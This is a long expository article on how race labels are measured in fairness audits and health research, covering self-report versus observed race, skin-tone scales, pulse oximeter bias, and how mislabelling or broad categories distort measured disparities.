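Self-report is a more reliable standard for some groups than for others. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) describes five surveys that asked the same people about their race several years apart. About 4% of those who first answered White or Black later gave a different answer, compared with 20% of those who first answered Hispanic and 52% of those who first said they were mixed race. When a hospital records a Black patient as White, the hospital is therefore probably wrong. The 20% rate is also too low to explain why courts failed to record 84% of Hispanic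 defendants as Hispanic. For a mixed-race patient, a single mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error in the record, because the patient might have answered differently on another day.

Two sets of self-reports can give conflicting totals. In a 2016 federal survey, 11.3% of state prisoners reported two or more races. In Finlay and colleagues' composite, which comes mostly from people's own answers or their families', only 0.4% of prisoners were multiracial or of some other race. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics uses the survey to adjust its official prison figures. Finlay and colleagues argue that this adjustment removes too many people from the single-race groups, and that the official figures for 2018 undercounted White prisoners by about 86,000 and Black prisoners by about 80,000.

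Finlay and colleagues point out that the official figures imply an imprisonment rate for multiracial people and those of other races more than three times the rate for Black people. That is hard to believe, since adults in the first group are better off than Black adults on every measure of education, income and employment the researchers examined. The number of prisoners came from one question and the size of the population from another, and people may have been more likely to choose several races on the first, so the high rate doesn't show that the prisoners who called themselves multiracial were mistaken. To calculate a reliable rate, an analyst needs both numbers to come from the same question, coded in the same way.

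## What self-reported race measures and what it leaves out

Many researchers treat self-report as the standard for checking other race labels, but few of them argue for it. The usual reasoning seems to be:

1. People are the authority on their own racial identity.
2. Racial identity is what an evaluation by race is about.
3. So the right label for the evaluation is the one people choose for themselves.

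It is hard to dispute that people know best how they identify. If Leila says she is Iranian, no clerk or geneticist knows better than she does how she sees herself. She might tick the wrong box by accident, but she is also best placed to correct it. It is much less certain that self-reported race is the right label for studying racial disparities, because many of them arise from something other than how people identify.

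### A landlord, a pulse oximeter and an inherited disease

Suppose a landlord turns away applicants who look Latino to him. He refuses to rent a flat to Leila, whom strangers usually take for Latina but who ticks Asian on forms. An auditor who groups applicants by self-reported race will count the refusal under Asian, and so will understate how badly the landlord treats people he thinks are Latino. The landlord never saw Leila's form, so the auditor needs her observed race, which is the race others take her to be.

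Police records show that perception can matter in this way. Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, used records of 6.1 million traffic stops in Arizona, Colorado and Texas, where state patrol officers record the race they perceive. They found 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another, and compared each driver's stops with one another:

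yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βXᵢₜ + δrᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is 1 if an officer searched driver i at stop t, and rᵢₜ is 1 if the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic and 0 if white. X holds controls such as the place and time of the stop, αᵢ covers everything about the driver that stays the same across stops, and ε is chance variation. The estimate of δ was 0.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7%. If r were the driver's self-reported race, it would normally be the same at every stop, so αᵢ would absorb it, making δ impossible to estimate.

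Gera and Pierson acknowledge that an officer may sometimes write "Hispanic" because a search has already taken place, and point out that this would also be a worrying bias. Their estimate stayed similar when they allowed for differences between officers. The estimate applies only to drivers whose race is recorded inconsistently, and officers may treat them differently from drivers whom every officer sees as Hispanic.

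When Airbnb set up an audit of discrimination on its home rental platform in 2020, it chose to measure perceived race, also called observed race, because hosts who discriminate go by what a guest's name or photo suggests to them. An outside partner assigned the labels from first names and profile photos. In 2022 Airbnb reported that US guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. The partner's raters may see a photo differently from hosts, but their labels should be closer to what hosts respond to than self-reported race would be.

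A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines two wavelengths of light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the reading too high for people with darker skin. The relevant dimension of race here is phenotype, specifically skin tone, because the reading does not depend on how patients identify or how anyone else judges their race.

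Comparisons by race still helped expose the problem with pulse oximeters. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study of patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%. The true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. Researchers often have to compare patients by race because, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes, hospitals don't routinely record skin pigmentation.

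Race is a poor guide to which individual patients a pulse oximeter will misread. In *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024) examined 579 surgical patients in California. Research staff had rated each patient's skin tone from 0 to 10, and the scores ranged from 1 to 9 among patients who called themselves Black and from 1 to 6 among those who called themselves White.

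Marlar and colleagues found no clinically important difference in the oximeter's accuracy by skin tone or race. This is weak evidence that the device works equally well for everyone, since only 25 of the patients scored 6 or more for skin tone. All the readings also came from one company's technology, and the patients came from trials that the company sponsored.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly. They tested five oximeters that England's health service had given to Covid patients to use at home. The 903 people in the study were in intensive care, where staff could compare each reading with a blood sample. A handheld instrument measured light reflected from the back of each patient's hand, and the researchers converted the result into an angle:

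ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

Researchers testing pulse oximeters had a skin measurement for all 903 patients, but hospital records gave an ethnic group for only 737. The measurement was an angle calculated from L*, how light the skin is, and b*, how yellow or blue it is. A larger angle means lighter skin. The health service had told patients at home to seek help if their oximeter read 94% or less. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the oximeter read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for patients with lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with darker skin, depending on the model.

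The risk of sickle cell disease, a blood disorder, is linked to ancestry. A child can develop it after inheriting an altered haemoglobin gene from both parents. The gene is most common among people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa and parts of the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India. A screening programme that tested only people who tick "Black" would miss carriers with Greek or Indian ancestors. Asking where a person's family came from would work better, and a blood test would show whether they carry the gene.

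### Choosing the measure by the process under study

Hanna and colleagues conclude from cases like these that race affects people's lives through many processes, which respond to different dimensions of race. They argue that researchers should first decide which process they are studying and then choose a measure of the relevant dimension. Otherwise, researchers may misjudge how large a disparity is. The paper's table, adapted from Roth's, lists outcomes that each dimension may suit.

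| Dimension | Examples of outcomes |
|---|---|
| Racial identity | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
| Self-classification | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, after interaction | Discrimination in housing and at work |
| Reflected race | Discrimination as people perceive it |
| Phenotype | Discrimination, criminal justice, provision of health care |

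The table is a starting point, and an analyst can't apply it mechanically. For example, it lists rates of disease under self-classification, but self-classification would be the wrong choice for sickle cell disease.

Hanna and colleagues add that analysts should first ask whether they need to compare racial groups. They cite a survey of 13 US jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software used police data from periods when the jurisdiction was under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. An auditor could object to those nine systems because of the data they used, without needing race labels.

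Their rule is easiest to follow when one known person or device links the label to the outcome, as in the landlord and oximeter cases. It is harder to apply to the model that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Past spending on a patient may have depended on insurance, distance to a clinic and how doctors perceived the patient, and no single dimension of race covers all of these. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible. An auditor who can't do that, and doesn't yet know what causes a disparity, can reasonably start with self-report.

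### The defence of self-report

Supporters of self-report can accept all three cases and still defend it as the best label for general use, partly on ethical grounds. People who answer a question about race know that the label exists and can usually refuse to give one, whereas people labelled by a stranger from a photograph often don't know and can't refuse. Asking also avoids letting an official or a company decide someone's race, as US census-takers once did.

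Hanna and colleagues share some of this concern, although they favour measuring other dimensions of race. They warn researchers against sorting people by facial measurements because of the history of physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces. Its followers used it to promote racism and eugenics.

These are good reasons to ask people before labelling them, but they don't make identity the right thing to measure. An auditor could ask volunteers for permission to have raters judge their race from photographs, or ask them what race strangers usually take them for. The answers to that question would still be self-reported, and would probably be closer to what a landlord sees than their stated identity.

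Defenders of self-report also argue that it makes labels easier to compare with official statistics. Rademakers and van Hoorn (2024) note in *How Racial Measures Affect the Estimation of Racial Inequality* that governments use self-report for those statistics. A city that wants to know whether a hiring model selects Black residents in proportion to their share of the population needs labels it can compare with the census. Self-report is the obvious choice there, provided the labels come from a question similar to the one on the census.

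The most practical defence of using self-reported race is that it matches other dimensions of race for most people, so the choice of label should seldom change a result. Researchers can test this by calculating the same disparity with different race labels.

### How much the choice changes results

Rademakers and van Hoorn used the same survey as Saperstein and Penner, with up to 82,154 yearly observations of 6,670 people. They divided the sample into White people and everyone else in four ways, using either the person's own answer or the interviewer's judgement, from either the start of the survey or later. The gaps below allow for differences in age, region, year and the interviewer's race.

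| Source of the race label | Income gap | Gap in home ownership | Gap in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, 1979 | 34.1% | 18.9 points | 5.8 points |
| Self-report, as an adult | 42.7% | 24.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Interviewer, 1979 | 41.9% | 24.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Interviewer, 1998 | 45.3% | 26.9 points | 7.7 points |

The largest gap in home ownership is more than 40% larger than the smallest. Rademakers and van Hoorn conclude that researchers should not compare studies that use different measures. But most of the variation comes from the first row. Without it, the income gap ranges only from 41.9% to 45.3%.

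The 1979 question also differed from the others because its answers were origins, such as English or Mexican, which a researcher had to convert into White or not White. The low figures in the first row may therefore reflect a different question as much as a different dimension of race. Rademakers and van Hoorn date the adult self-report to 1998, but they probably used the 2002 answers, because the survey did not ask people their race in 1998.

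The two adult measures usually agreed. Interviewers recorded 96% of the people who called themselves White as White, and about 90% of the others as not White. This supports the defenders' reply for broad comparisons such as White against everyone else, but gives it much less support for smaller groups. In the prison survey, for example, reflected race differed from self-report for most Latino prisoners.

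Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, used finer categories from the same survey. They tested 29 ways of coding race on five outcomes: wages, salary, unemployment, depression and whether a school had ever suspended or expelled the person. They analysed women and men separately, which gave ten comparisons. To judge which coding best accounted for each outcome, they used two standard scores:

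AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of people. Lower scores are better. AIC and BIC both penalise a model for extra categories, but with 4,000 people the BIC penalty is about four times as large as the AIC penalty. Analysts usually count a difference of ten points as very strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

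The survey's default race variable, known as the screener, sorts people into Black, Hispanic and neither. Survey staff built it in 1978 from interviewers' observations, the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames. Interviewers were told to code Filipinos as Hispanic.

The survey's guide recommends the screener, and every data download includes it. Researchers often rename its "neither" group White. But the screener was not the best-fitting measure for any outcome, trailing the best by 11 to 71 points, and by 32 on average.

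Some form of self-report fitted best by AIC in all ten comparisons, usually the detailed 1979 list of origins, but the interviewers' records often did better by BIC. These comparisons don't cleanly separate the effects of identity and perception, because the measures also differed in other ways. Respondents had far more options than interviewers, while the interviewers' records combined many rounds of the survey, which would have reduced the effect of any single mistake.

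Using both self-reported race and race as seen by interviewers improved the AIC score in all ten comparisons, by 5 to 31 points in eight of them. For example, a model of school discipline among women predicted from self-report alone that 29.2% of those who called themselves Black had been suspended or expelled. The figure fell to 21.9% when the model also included whether interviewers always saw a woman as Black.

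Williams-Baron and Saperstein take this as a sign that teachers' perceptions of students matter. That is plausible, but the interviewers were not the women's teachers, and they recorded most of their judgements years after the women had left school.

The choice of label can also determine whether a disparity appears. With the 2002 self-reports, predicted unemployment was almost the same for White men (3.61%) and Hispanic men (3.64%), while the screener data suggested a more substantial difference. An analyst looking for groups of men who needed help finding work could reach a different conclusion about Hispanic men depending on which column they used.

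A good fit doesn't make a label valid. Even the best model of wages explained only about 4% of the variation among women and 10% among men. If people's income influences how interviewers classify their race, the interviewers' labels will fit income better for that reason. Williams-Baron and Saperstein accept that fit can't determine which measure to use. Like Hanna and colleagues, they advise researchers to start with the process they think produces the inequality, and to state which measure they used and how they coded it.

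### How consistently datasets label faces

An auditor who uses observed race needs observers whose judgements are reasonably consistent. Khan and Fu tested this in 2021 with four collections of face photographs (BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW) that all include the four categories common in face datasets. For each collection, they trained an image classifier to reproduce its labels and then tested the classifier on the other three.

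| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on the other datasets, although they all had the same task. To find out which faces caused the trouble, Khan and Fu measured how far the four classifiers agreed with one another, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

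κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Averaged over the datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White.

The differences were larger when Khan and Fu tested photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians and 0.47 for Filipinos. It was lowest, at 0.35, for Balochi people, who live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes, so classifiers agree about people who look typical of a category and disagree about others. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 to 49 photographs of each group, but the difference between Koreans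 and Balochi people is very large.

The disagreement could have arisen because each dataset was too small to cover the variety of human faces. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset had less data, but they usually agreed more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets. Khan and Fu infer that each dataset has its own rules for assigning race. But thirds of one dataset also share sources of photographs, which could explain some of the extra agreement.

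These classifiers are old, and a current model would probably learn each dataset's labels more accurately, but that would not make the datasets agree. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reaches a similar view based on the datasets' documentation, which hardly ever explains how the developers chose their categories. But it accepts that some tests for bias may be impossible without outside annotators.

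A later result, from *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of computer-generated faces, looks more encouraging. Two annotators identified the intended race of 93.0% and 90.5% of the faces, with a kappa of 0.92. But an image generator asked for an Asian or a Black face will probably produce a typical one, so this may show only that people agree about the easy cases.

### Skin tone scales

Some researchers avoid racial categories by recording skin tone instead. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that classifies faces by gender, because they considered race labels too unstable. Hanna and colleagues credit this work with moving computer vision research towards measuring appearance.

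The older of the two common skin-tone scales, the Fitzpatrick scale, has six types based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Its designer developed it mainly for white people, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that it represents darker skin poorly. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones and covers a wider range. Annotators normally compare a photograph with reference colours or faces and choose the closest.

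Even trained annotators often choose different skin tones for the same person. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) assembled 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One annotator placed everyone on the ten-tone Monk scale, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of the people. On average, pairs of annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Random choices would match 10% of the time and be within one step 28% of the time.

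The scale is good enough to separate light skin from dark skin, but a study that compares tone 4 with tone 5 will mostly be comparing annotators' guesses. Annotators' backgrounds also affect the labels. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) found that annotators from the same region were consistent with one another, but that the tones they chose differed somewhat between regions.

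The photograph is another source of error. Matias and colleagues warn that a person with the darkest tone on the Monk scale can look like a 3 under intense light. Lighting also distorts the results of software that reads skin colour from pixels. The angle that Martin and colleagues used also does not measure how red or green the skin is.

Self-rated skin tone isn't a clear standard either. In *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), 45 volunteers rated their own skin tone, and some of their answers differed from the tone that software computed from a photograph. The paper attributes this to biases in human perception. But it also notes that the Monk scale's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, so the software's answers may be no more correct than the volunteers'.

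Measuring skin color with an instrument held against the skin avoids most of these problems. Martin and colleagues took four readings per patient and got a typical standard error of 3 degrees, while patients with typical dark and light skin differed by about 90 degrees. But a developer who has only old photographs can't take such readings.

Researchers often don't report how they obtained their labels. *Skin Deep* (2023) reviewed computer vision papers that used skin tone and found that most of them, 41, described the labelling ambiguously. None of those 41 reported how much the annotators disagreed. Other papers in the review mixed skin tone with race.

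Skin tone is the right measure for testing an oximeter and a sensible one for testing a camera, but it captures only part of what a landlord reacts to in an applicant. An applicant named Leila and an Italian neighbour might have the same tone on the Monk Skin Tone scale and still get different replies from a landlord who has read their names.

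## How wrong labels and broad categories distort measured disparities

An analyst who treats self-reported race as the standard usually has to work with recorded race, and some entries will differ from what people would say. How much this distorts a measured disparity depends on how many labels are wrong and whose they are. The examples below define a person's true group as the one they would choose for themselves. This is a simplification, since some people's answers vary, but the calculations require a fixed standard.

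### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients who all have a certain disease, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. The model misses the disease in 10% of the patients in A and 20% of those in B, so the true gap in false-negative rates is 10 percentage points. Clerks have recorded 300 of the B patients as A and 160 of the A patients as B. Within each true group, the model misses the disease in mislabelled patients as often as in correctly labelled ones.

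| Recorded group | Truly A | Truly B | Missed by the model | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,840 | 300 | 784 + 60 = 844 | 10.4% |
| B | 160 | 1,700 | 16 + 340 = 356 | 19.1% |

The measured gap is 8.8 points. To see why, write a and b for the true rates, p for the share of recorded A patients who truly belong to A, and q for the same share in B. Each recorded group is a mixture:

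recorded rate for A = pa + (1 − p)b

recorded rate for B = qb + (1 − q)a

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

measured gap = (p + q − 1)(b − a)

Here p is 7,840/8,140, or 0.963, and q is 1,700/1,860, or 0.914. The factor p + q − 1 is 0.877, so a 10-point gap appears as 8.8 points. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Unless the labels are worse than random, the factor lies between 0 and 1, so errors of this kind can shrink a measured gap between two groups but can't create or reverse one.

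Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, similarly prove that the error in the measured gap is at most the true gap multiplied by (1 − p) + (1 − q), so the largest true gaps can lose the most points.

The factor doesn't depend on the model, so if a developer tests two models on the same patients, both gaps shrink in the same proportion and the fairer model should still look fairer. In an experiment with the COMPAS data, however, Zhu and colleagues inferred defendants' race from their surnames and found that disparities above 0.10 could appear as 0.02. The inferred labels also made one type of model look fairer than another when the opposite was true. Attenuation between two groups can't reverse the models' ranking, so the label errors were probably related to the models' predictions, unless the comparison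 involved more than two groups.

The shares p and q also depend on the size of each group. Hudson and colleagues cite a study in which health records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of everyone else. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients are Black, records this accurate will list 709 of them as Black, along with 108 other patients, and the factor is 0.84. If only 200 are Black, the records will list 142 of them and 118 others, and the factor falls to 0.54. With the same error rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.4 points in the first case and 5.4 in the second.

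Since p can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed q. Fewer than a fifth of the patients recorded as Pacific Islander in the linked health records belonged to that group in the census data. This limit therefore helps explain why the diabetes gap between Pacific Islander and White patients was only 1.4 points with the health records' labels but about 7 points with the census labels. The result matches the formula closely partly by luck, because the mislabelled patients came from several groups. Dilution can also raise a group's measured rate. Ouyang and colleagues found that rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose, was 4.8 points less common among Pacific Islanders with the census labels than with the health records' labels.

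Collecting more data doesn't correct this error. With 10,000 patients, a 95% confidence interval around the measured gap of 8.8 points would run from about 6.9 to 10.7, which includes the true value. With a million patients and the same error rates, it would run from about 8.6 to 9.0, which excludes it. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, simulated a related case in which each person gets their most probable label. In the main simulation, the confidence interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

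### Errors related to the outcome

The formula fails under differential error, when the model misses mislabelled patients more or less often than other members of their true group. We can see its effect by keeping the same 460 wrong labels and a true miss rate of 20% for group B as a whole, but changing how often the model misses the 300 B patients recorded as A.

| Rate among the 300 mislabelled B patients | Recorded rate for A | Recorded rate for B | Measured gap |
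|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 21.6% | 11.7 points |
| 14% | 10.1% | 20.1% | 10.0 points |
| 20% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 8.8 points |
| 40% | 11.1% | 15.9% | 4.8 points |

In the first row, the clerks recorded the B patients for whom the model works best as A. This raises A's measured performance and lowers B's, so the measured gap is larger than the true one. In the last row, they recorded the B patients for whom the model works worst as A, and the measured gap is less than half the true one. An analyst who knows only that 4.6% of labels are wrong can't tell which row applies.

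Either pattern could occur in a hospital. Clerks are more likely to guess the race of a patient who arrives unconscious, and a model may do badly on such patients because they can't describe their symptoms. But if clerks tend to mistake better-off members of group B for members of group A, the mislabelled patients may have fuller medical histories, which would make them easier to diagnose.

In the linked health records, 22% of patients whose labels didn't match the census data were 65 or older, compared with 36% of those whose labels matched. A model that works less well for older people could therefore produce differential error. But part of the age difference may arise because mismatches are most common in groups with younger members, and that part would not matter within a group.

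Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, offer a way to work with labels whose errors are unknown. They wrote their formula for probabilities of belonging to a group, but it also works for ordinary labels. For the false-negative rate of group B, it is

bias = [F(1 − f)ε − f(1 − F)ε′] / s

F is the false-negative rate for all patients, f is the measured false-negative rate for B, and s is B's true share of the patients with the disease. ε is the share of patients the model missed who were recorded as B, minus the share who truly belong to B. ε′ is the same difference among patients the model detected.

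In the first row of the table, ε is 0.1 points and ε′ is −1.6 points. The labels put almost the right number of missed patients in group B but leave out many of the detected ones, so the measured rate is 1.6 points too high.

An analyst without true labels can calculate F and f, and can often estimate s from earlier research on who gets the disease. The analyst can then try a range of values for ε and ε′. If each could be anywhere from −2 to 2 points, a measured rate of 21.6% would be consistent with a true rate between about 18.7% and 24.4%. That range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a single number, and it lets a regulator see which assumption about the labels would make a disparity disappear.

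### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, labeling errors that are unrelated to the outcome can widen a measured gap as well as shrink it. In the court records that Finlay and colleagues studied, about 16% of the people recorded as White were Hispanic. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 10% of White defendants and 20% of Black defendants, and the courts record every Black defendant correctly. If the score wrongly flags 5% of Hispanic defendants, the rate for defendants recorded as White will be 9.2%, and the gap between Black and White defendants will appear to be 10.8 points instead of 10. If it wrongly flags 20% of Hispanic defendants, the gap will appear to be 8.4 points.

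Mislabelling can even create a gap between groups that have the same true rate. If the true rate were 10% for both White and Black defendants and 20% for Hispanic defendants, the recorded White rate would be 11.6%, and the score would seem worse for White defendants than for Black defendants.

A misclassification matrix can describe any number of groups. Let each row of M be a recorded group, and let the entries in the row be the shares of its members who truly belong to each group. If r lists the true rates and s the recorded ones, and the errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, then

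s = Mr

The two-group equations are a special case, in which the rows of M are (p, 1 − p) and (1 − q, q).

### Correcting the rates with a validation sample

If an analyst knows M, inverting it recovers the true rates:

r = M⁻¹s

To estimate M, the analyst can ask a random sample of the patients for their race and compare the answers with the records. For two groups with recorded rates s₁ for A and s₂ for B, the inversion is

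a = [qs₁ − (1 − p)s₂] / (p + q − 1)

b = [ps₂ − (1 − q)s₁] / (p + q − 1)

Given the unrounded values of the recorded rates, 10.4% and 19.1%, these equations return exactly 10% and 20%. The analyst needs true labels only for the sample, which takes much less work than asking everyone again. The sample must come from the people used to calculate the rate, which for a false-negative rate means patients with the disease. A matrix from another hospital may not work even if its clerks make the same mistakes, because p and q change with the size of each group.

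Small groups make the correction unreliable. In the case where 200 of 10,000 patients are Black, a validation sample of 500 would include only about 13 people recorded as Black. The estimate of q could easily be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82. A measured gap of 5.4 points would then correspond to a true gap between 7 and 20 points, even if the recorded rates were exact. The analyst can improve the estimate by deliberately sampling more people from the small recorded group.

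If the errors are differential, the correction can move the estimate further from the true gap. When the model misses only 5% of the mislabelled B patients, the measured gap of 11.7 points is already too large, and dividing it by 0.877 raises it to 13.4.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate matrix for each prediction. In the same example, clerks recorded 15 of the 400 missed B patients as A (4%), but 285 of the 1,600 detected ones (18%). Correcting the counts of missed and detected patients separately gives the right answer. But a random validation sample of 500 would contain only about 20 missed B patients, with perhaps one mislabeled, which is too few to estimate the matrix for missed patients reliably.

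M does not always have an inverse. If a clinic's form has no multiracial option, M has fewer rows than columns because no recorded group corresponds to multiracial patients. The records then can't determine the rate for those patients. The same problem arises if two recorded groups contain the same mixture of people, since the labels can't be used to tell those people apart.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a method that needs no validation sample. It uses three imperfect labels for each person and estimates the matrices from how often the labels agree. The simplest version assumes that errors in the three labels are independent within each true group. Police, jail and court records would violate this assumption because all three often repeat the arresting officer's entry.

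A corrected rate also depends on the answers in the validation sample, which some people would change if asked again. Inverting the matrix estimates the rates an analyst would have found using the validation sample's question and coding rules. A different question could classify multiracial people differently, which could change the matrix and the "corrected" gap.

### Dropping people who have no label

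Analysts often leave out people whose race is missing. Every remaining label may be correct, but the people behind them may not represent their group. If a share m of a group has no label, then

rate for the whole group = labelled rate + m × (unlabelled rate − labelled rate)

Dropping people who have no race label leaves a gap unchanged only if it shifts the rate by the same amount in both groups. In the linked health records, using census labels to include these patients lowered the diabetes rate by about 0.9 percentage points for White patients and 2.6 for Pacific Islanders, which narrowed the gap between them.

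Some race labels are missing at first but added later. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, used records that show when each patient's race reached a national registry of primary care practices. Of the 5.3 million adults whose race eventually appeared, 73% had some delay, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days.

The researchers then reconstructed what an analyst would have found just after the first quarter of 2018, when 41% of the 1.78 million patients in the analysis had no race on file. They compared these results with those for the same patients and quarter once every label had arrived. Across six diagnoses, tests and procedures, the early rates were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, and most were too low.

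The gaps between groups were more accurate than the rates themselves, because many of the rates were wrong in the same direction. For a common blood test for diabetes, the early rates were off by 4.8 points on average and the gaps by 1.3. But some gaps nearly disappeared. In Arkansas, Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients seemed to have almost the same rate of high blood pressure, when the true difference was more than 5 points. In individual practices, 13% of the early rates were off by more than 10 points.

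Gosciak and colleagues found that patients whose race labels arrived late were older and less healthy, and visited more often. Using the same registry, Ouyang and colleagues found that White patients with no label were less likely to have diabetes than other White patients. These results are compatible because Gosciak and colleagues excluded anyone whose race never appeared. Patients counted as late only if the registry later received a label, which is more likely for people who keep returning to the doctor. Patients who come only once may be healthier. Dropping unlabelled patients can therefore make a disease look rarer or more common, depending on how long the analyst has waited for labels.

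Gosciak and colleagues also tried filling in the missing labels with probabilities based on names and addresses, but this did not reliably reduce the errors.

### Broad categories as mixtures

A broad category can hide a disparity even if every label is correct. Suppose 70% of the patients recorded as Asian belong to a subgroup in which a model misses 8% of cases, and 30% belong to one in which it misses 20%. The rate for the whole category is

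0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 20% = 11.6%

If the rate for White patients is also 11.6%, an audit will find no disparity, although the model misses one in five patients in the smaller subgroup. The category's rate is a weighted average, as in a mislabelled group, with the subgroups' shares in place of p and 1 − p. The smaller the subgroup, the harder its higher miss rate is to detect in that average. If it made up only 5% of the category, the category's rate would be 8.6%. The rate also depends on where the hospital is. In a city where the original proportions were reversed, the same model would miss 16.4% of Asian patients.

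Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured the disparities that broad categories hide. They used 418,000 emergency visits to the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC, and sorted patients both into four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and into 26 detailed ones. They tested two existing medical scores and three models of their own, which predicted whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within three days.

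Movva and colleagues used four performance measures to compare how much their models' performance varied between the four broad groups and within them. They calculated the standard deviation across the broad groups, and the average standard deviation across the detailed groups within each one. The variation within broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large.

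Small groups produce noisier results, which could make the detailed groups look more varied than they are. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups to about the size of the detailed ones, and the same combinations still showed more variation within groups. But results for individual groups can be very uncertain. For example, Cuban patients made 779 visits, so at the average rate only about 23 would have led to a return.

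The comparison also weights every detailed group equally. The records had no further detail for 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients, and the researchers treated each of these two sets of patients as a detailed group. Their results therefore show how far a small group can differ from the broad average, but for most White and Black patients in the data, the broad average is probably close to their own group's average.

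Part of the variation came from differences between groups in how often each outcome occurred. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed a larger share of the Brazilian patients who needed admission. False-negative rates often differ between groups with different outcome rates, even when a model ranks patients equally well in both. However, the models' ability to rank patients by risk also varied between detailed groups, and differences in outcome rates didn't explain that.

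Nurses give each arriving patient an urgency score from 1 to 5. Movva and colleagues also found that, in three of the four broad groups, the link between this score and the patient's later condition varied between detailed groups. Adding a fixed correction for each group would not account for this variation, because it would not change the ranking of patients within a group.

### Later tests of detailed groups

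All of these patients came from one emergency department. Two later studies tested PREVENT on members of large California health systems. PREVENT is a set of equations that the American Heart Association published in 2023 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease.

In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 adults for up to ten years. Predicted cardiovascular risk was 1.18 times the observed risk for Asian adults overall, but the ratio ranged from 1.04 to 1.39 across Asian subgroups. For Pacific Islanders it was 0.86, so the equations underestimated their risk.

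Many older datasets combine these two groups into a single Asian or Pacific Islander category. Based on the number of people in each group who developed the disease, the ratio for the combined category would be about 1.15. A doctor relying on that figure would think the equations overestimated a Pacific Islander patient's risk, and might wrongly decide against treatment.

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 patients in Northern California. The slope of observed risk against predicted risk would ideally be 1, and is lower when the equations predict too much disease. It was 0.84 for Asian patients overall, but 0.99 for Asian Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients.

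Splitting the Hispanic category into more detailed groups made little difference. The slope was 1.02 for all Hispanic patients, 1.01 for Mexican patients and 1.04 for a leftover group that contained half of all Hispanic patients. There may be differences within that leftover group, but the result shows that splitting a category doesn't always uncover a disparity. Both studies found that the equations worked well overall, so they support checking detailed groups more than abandoning the equations.

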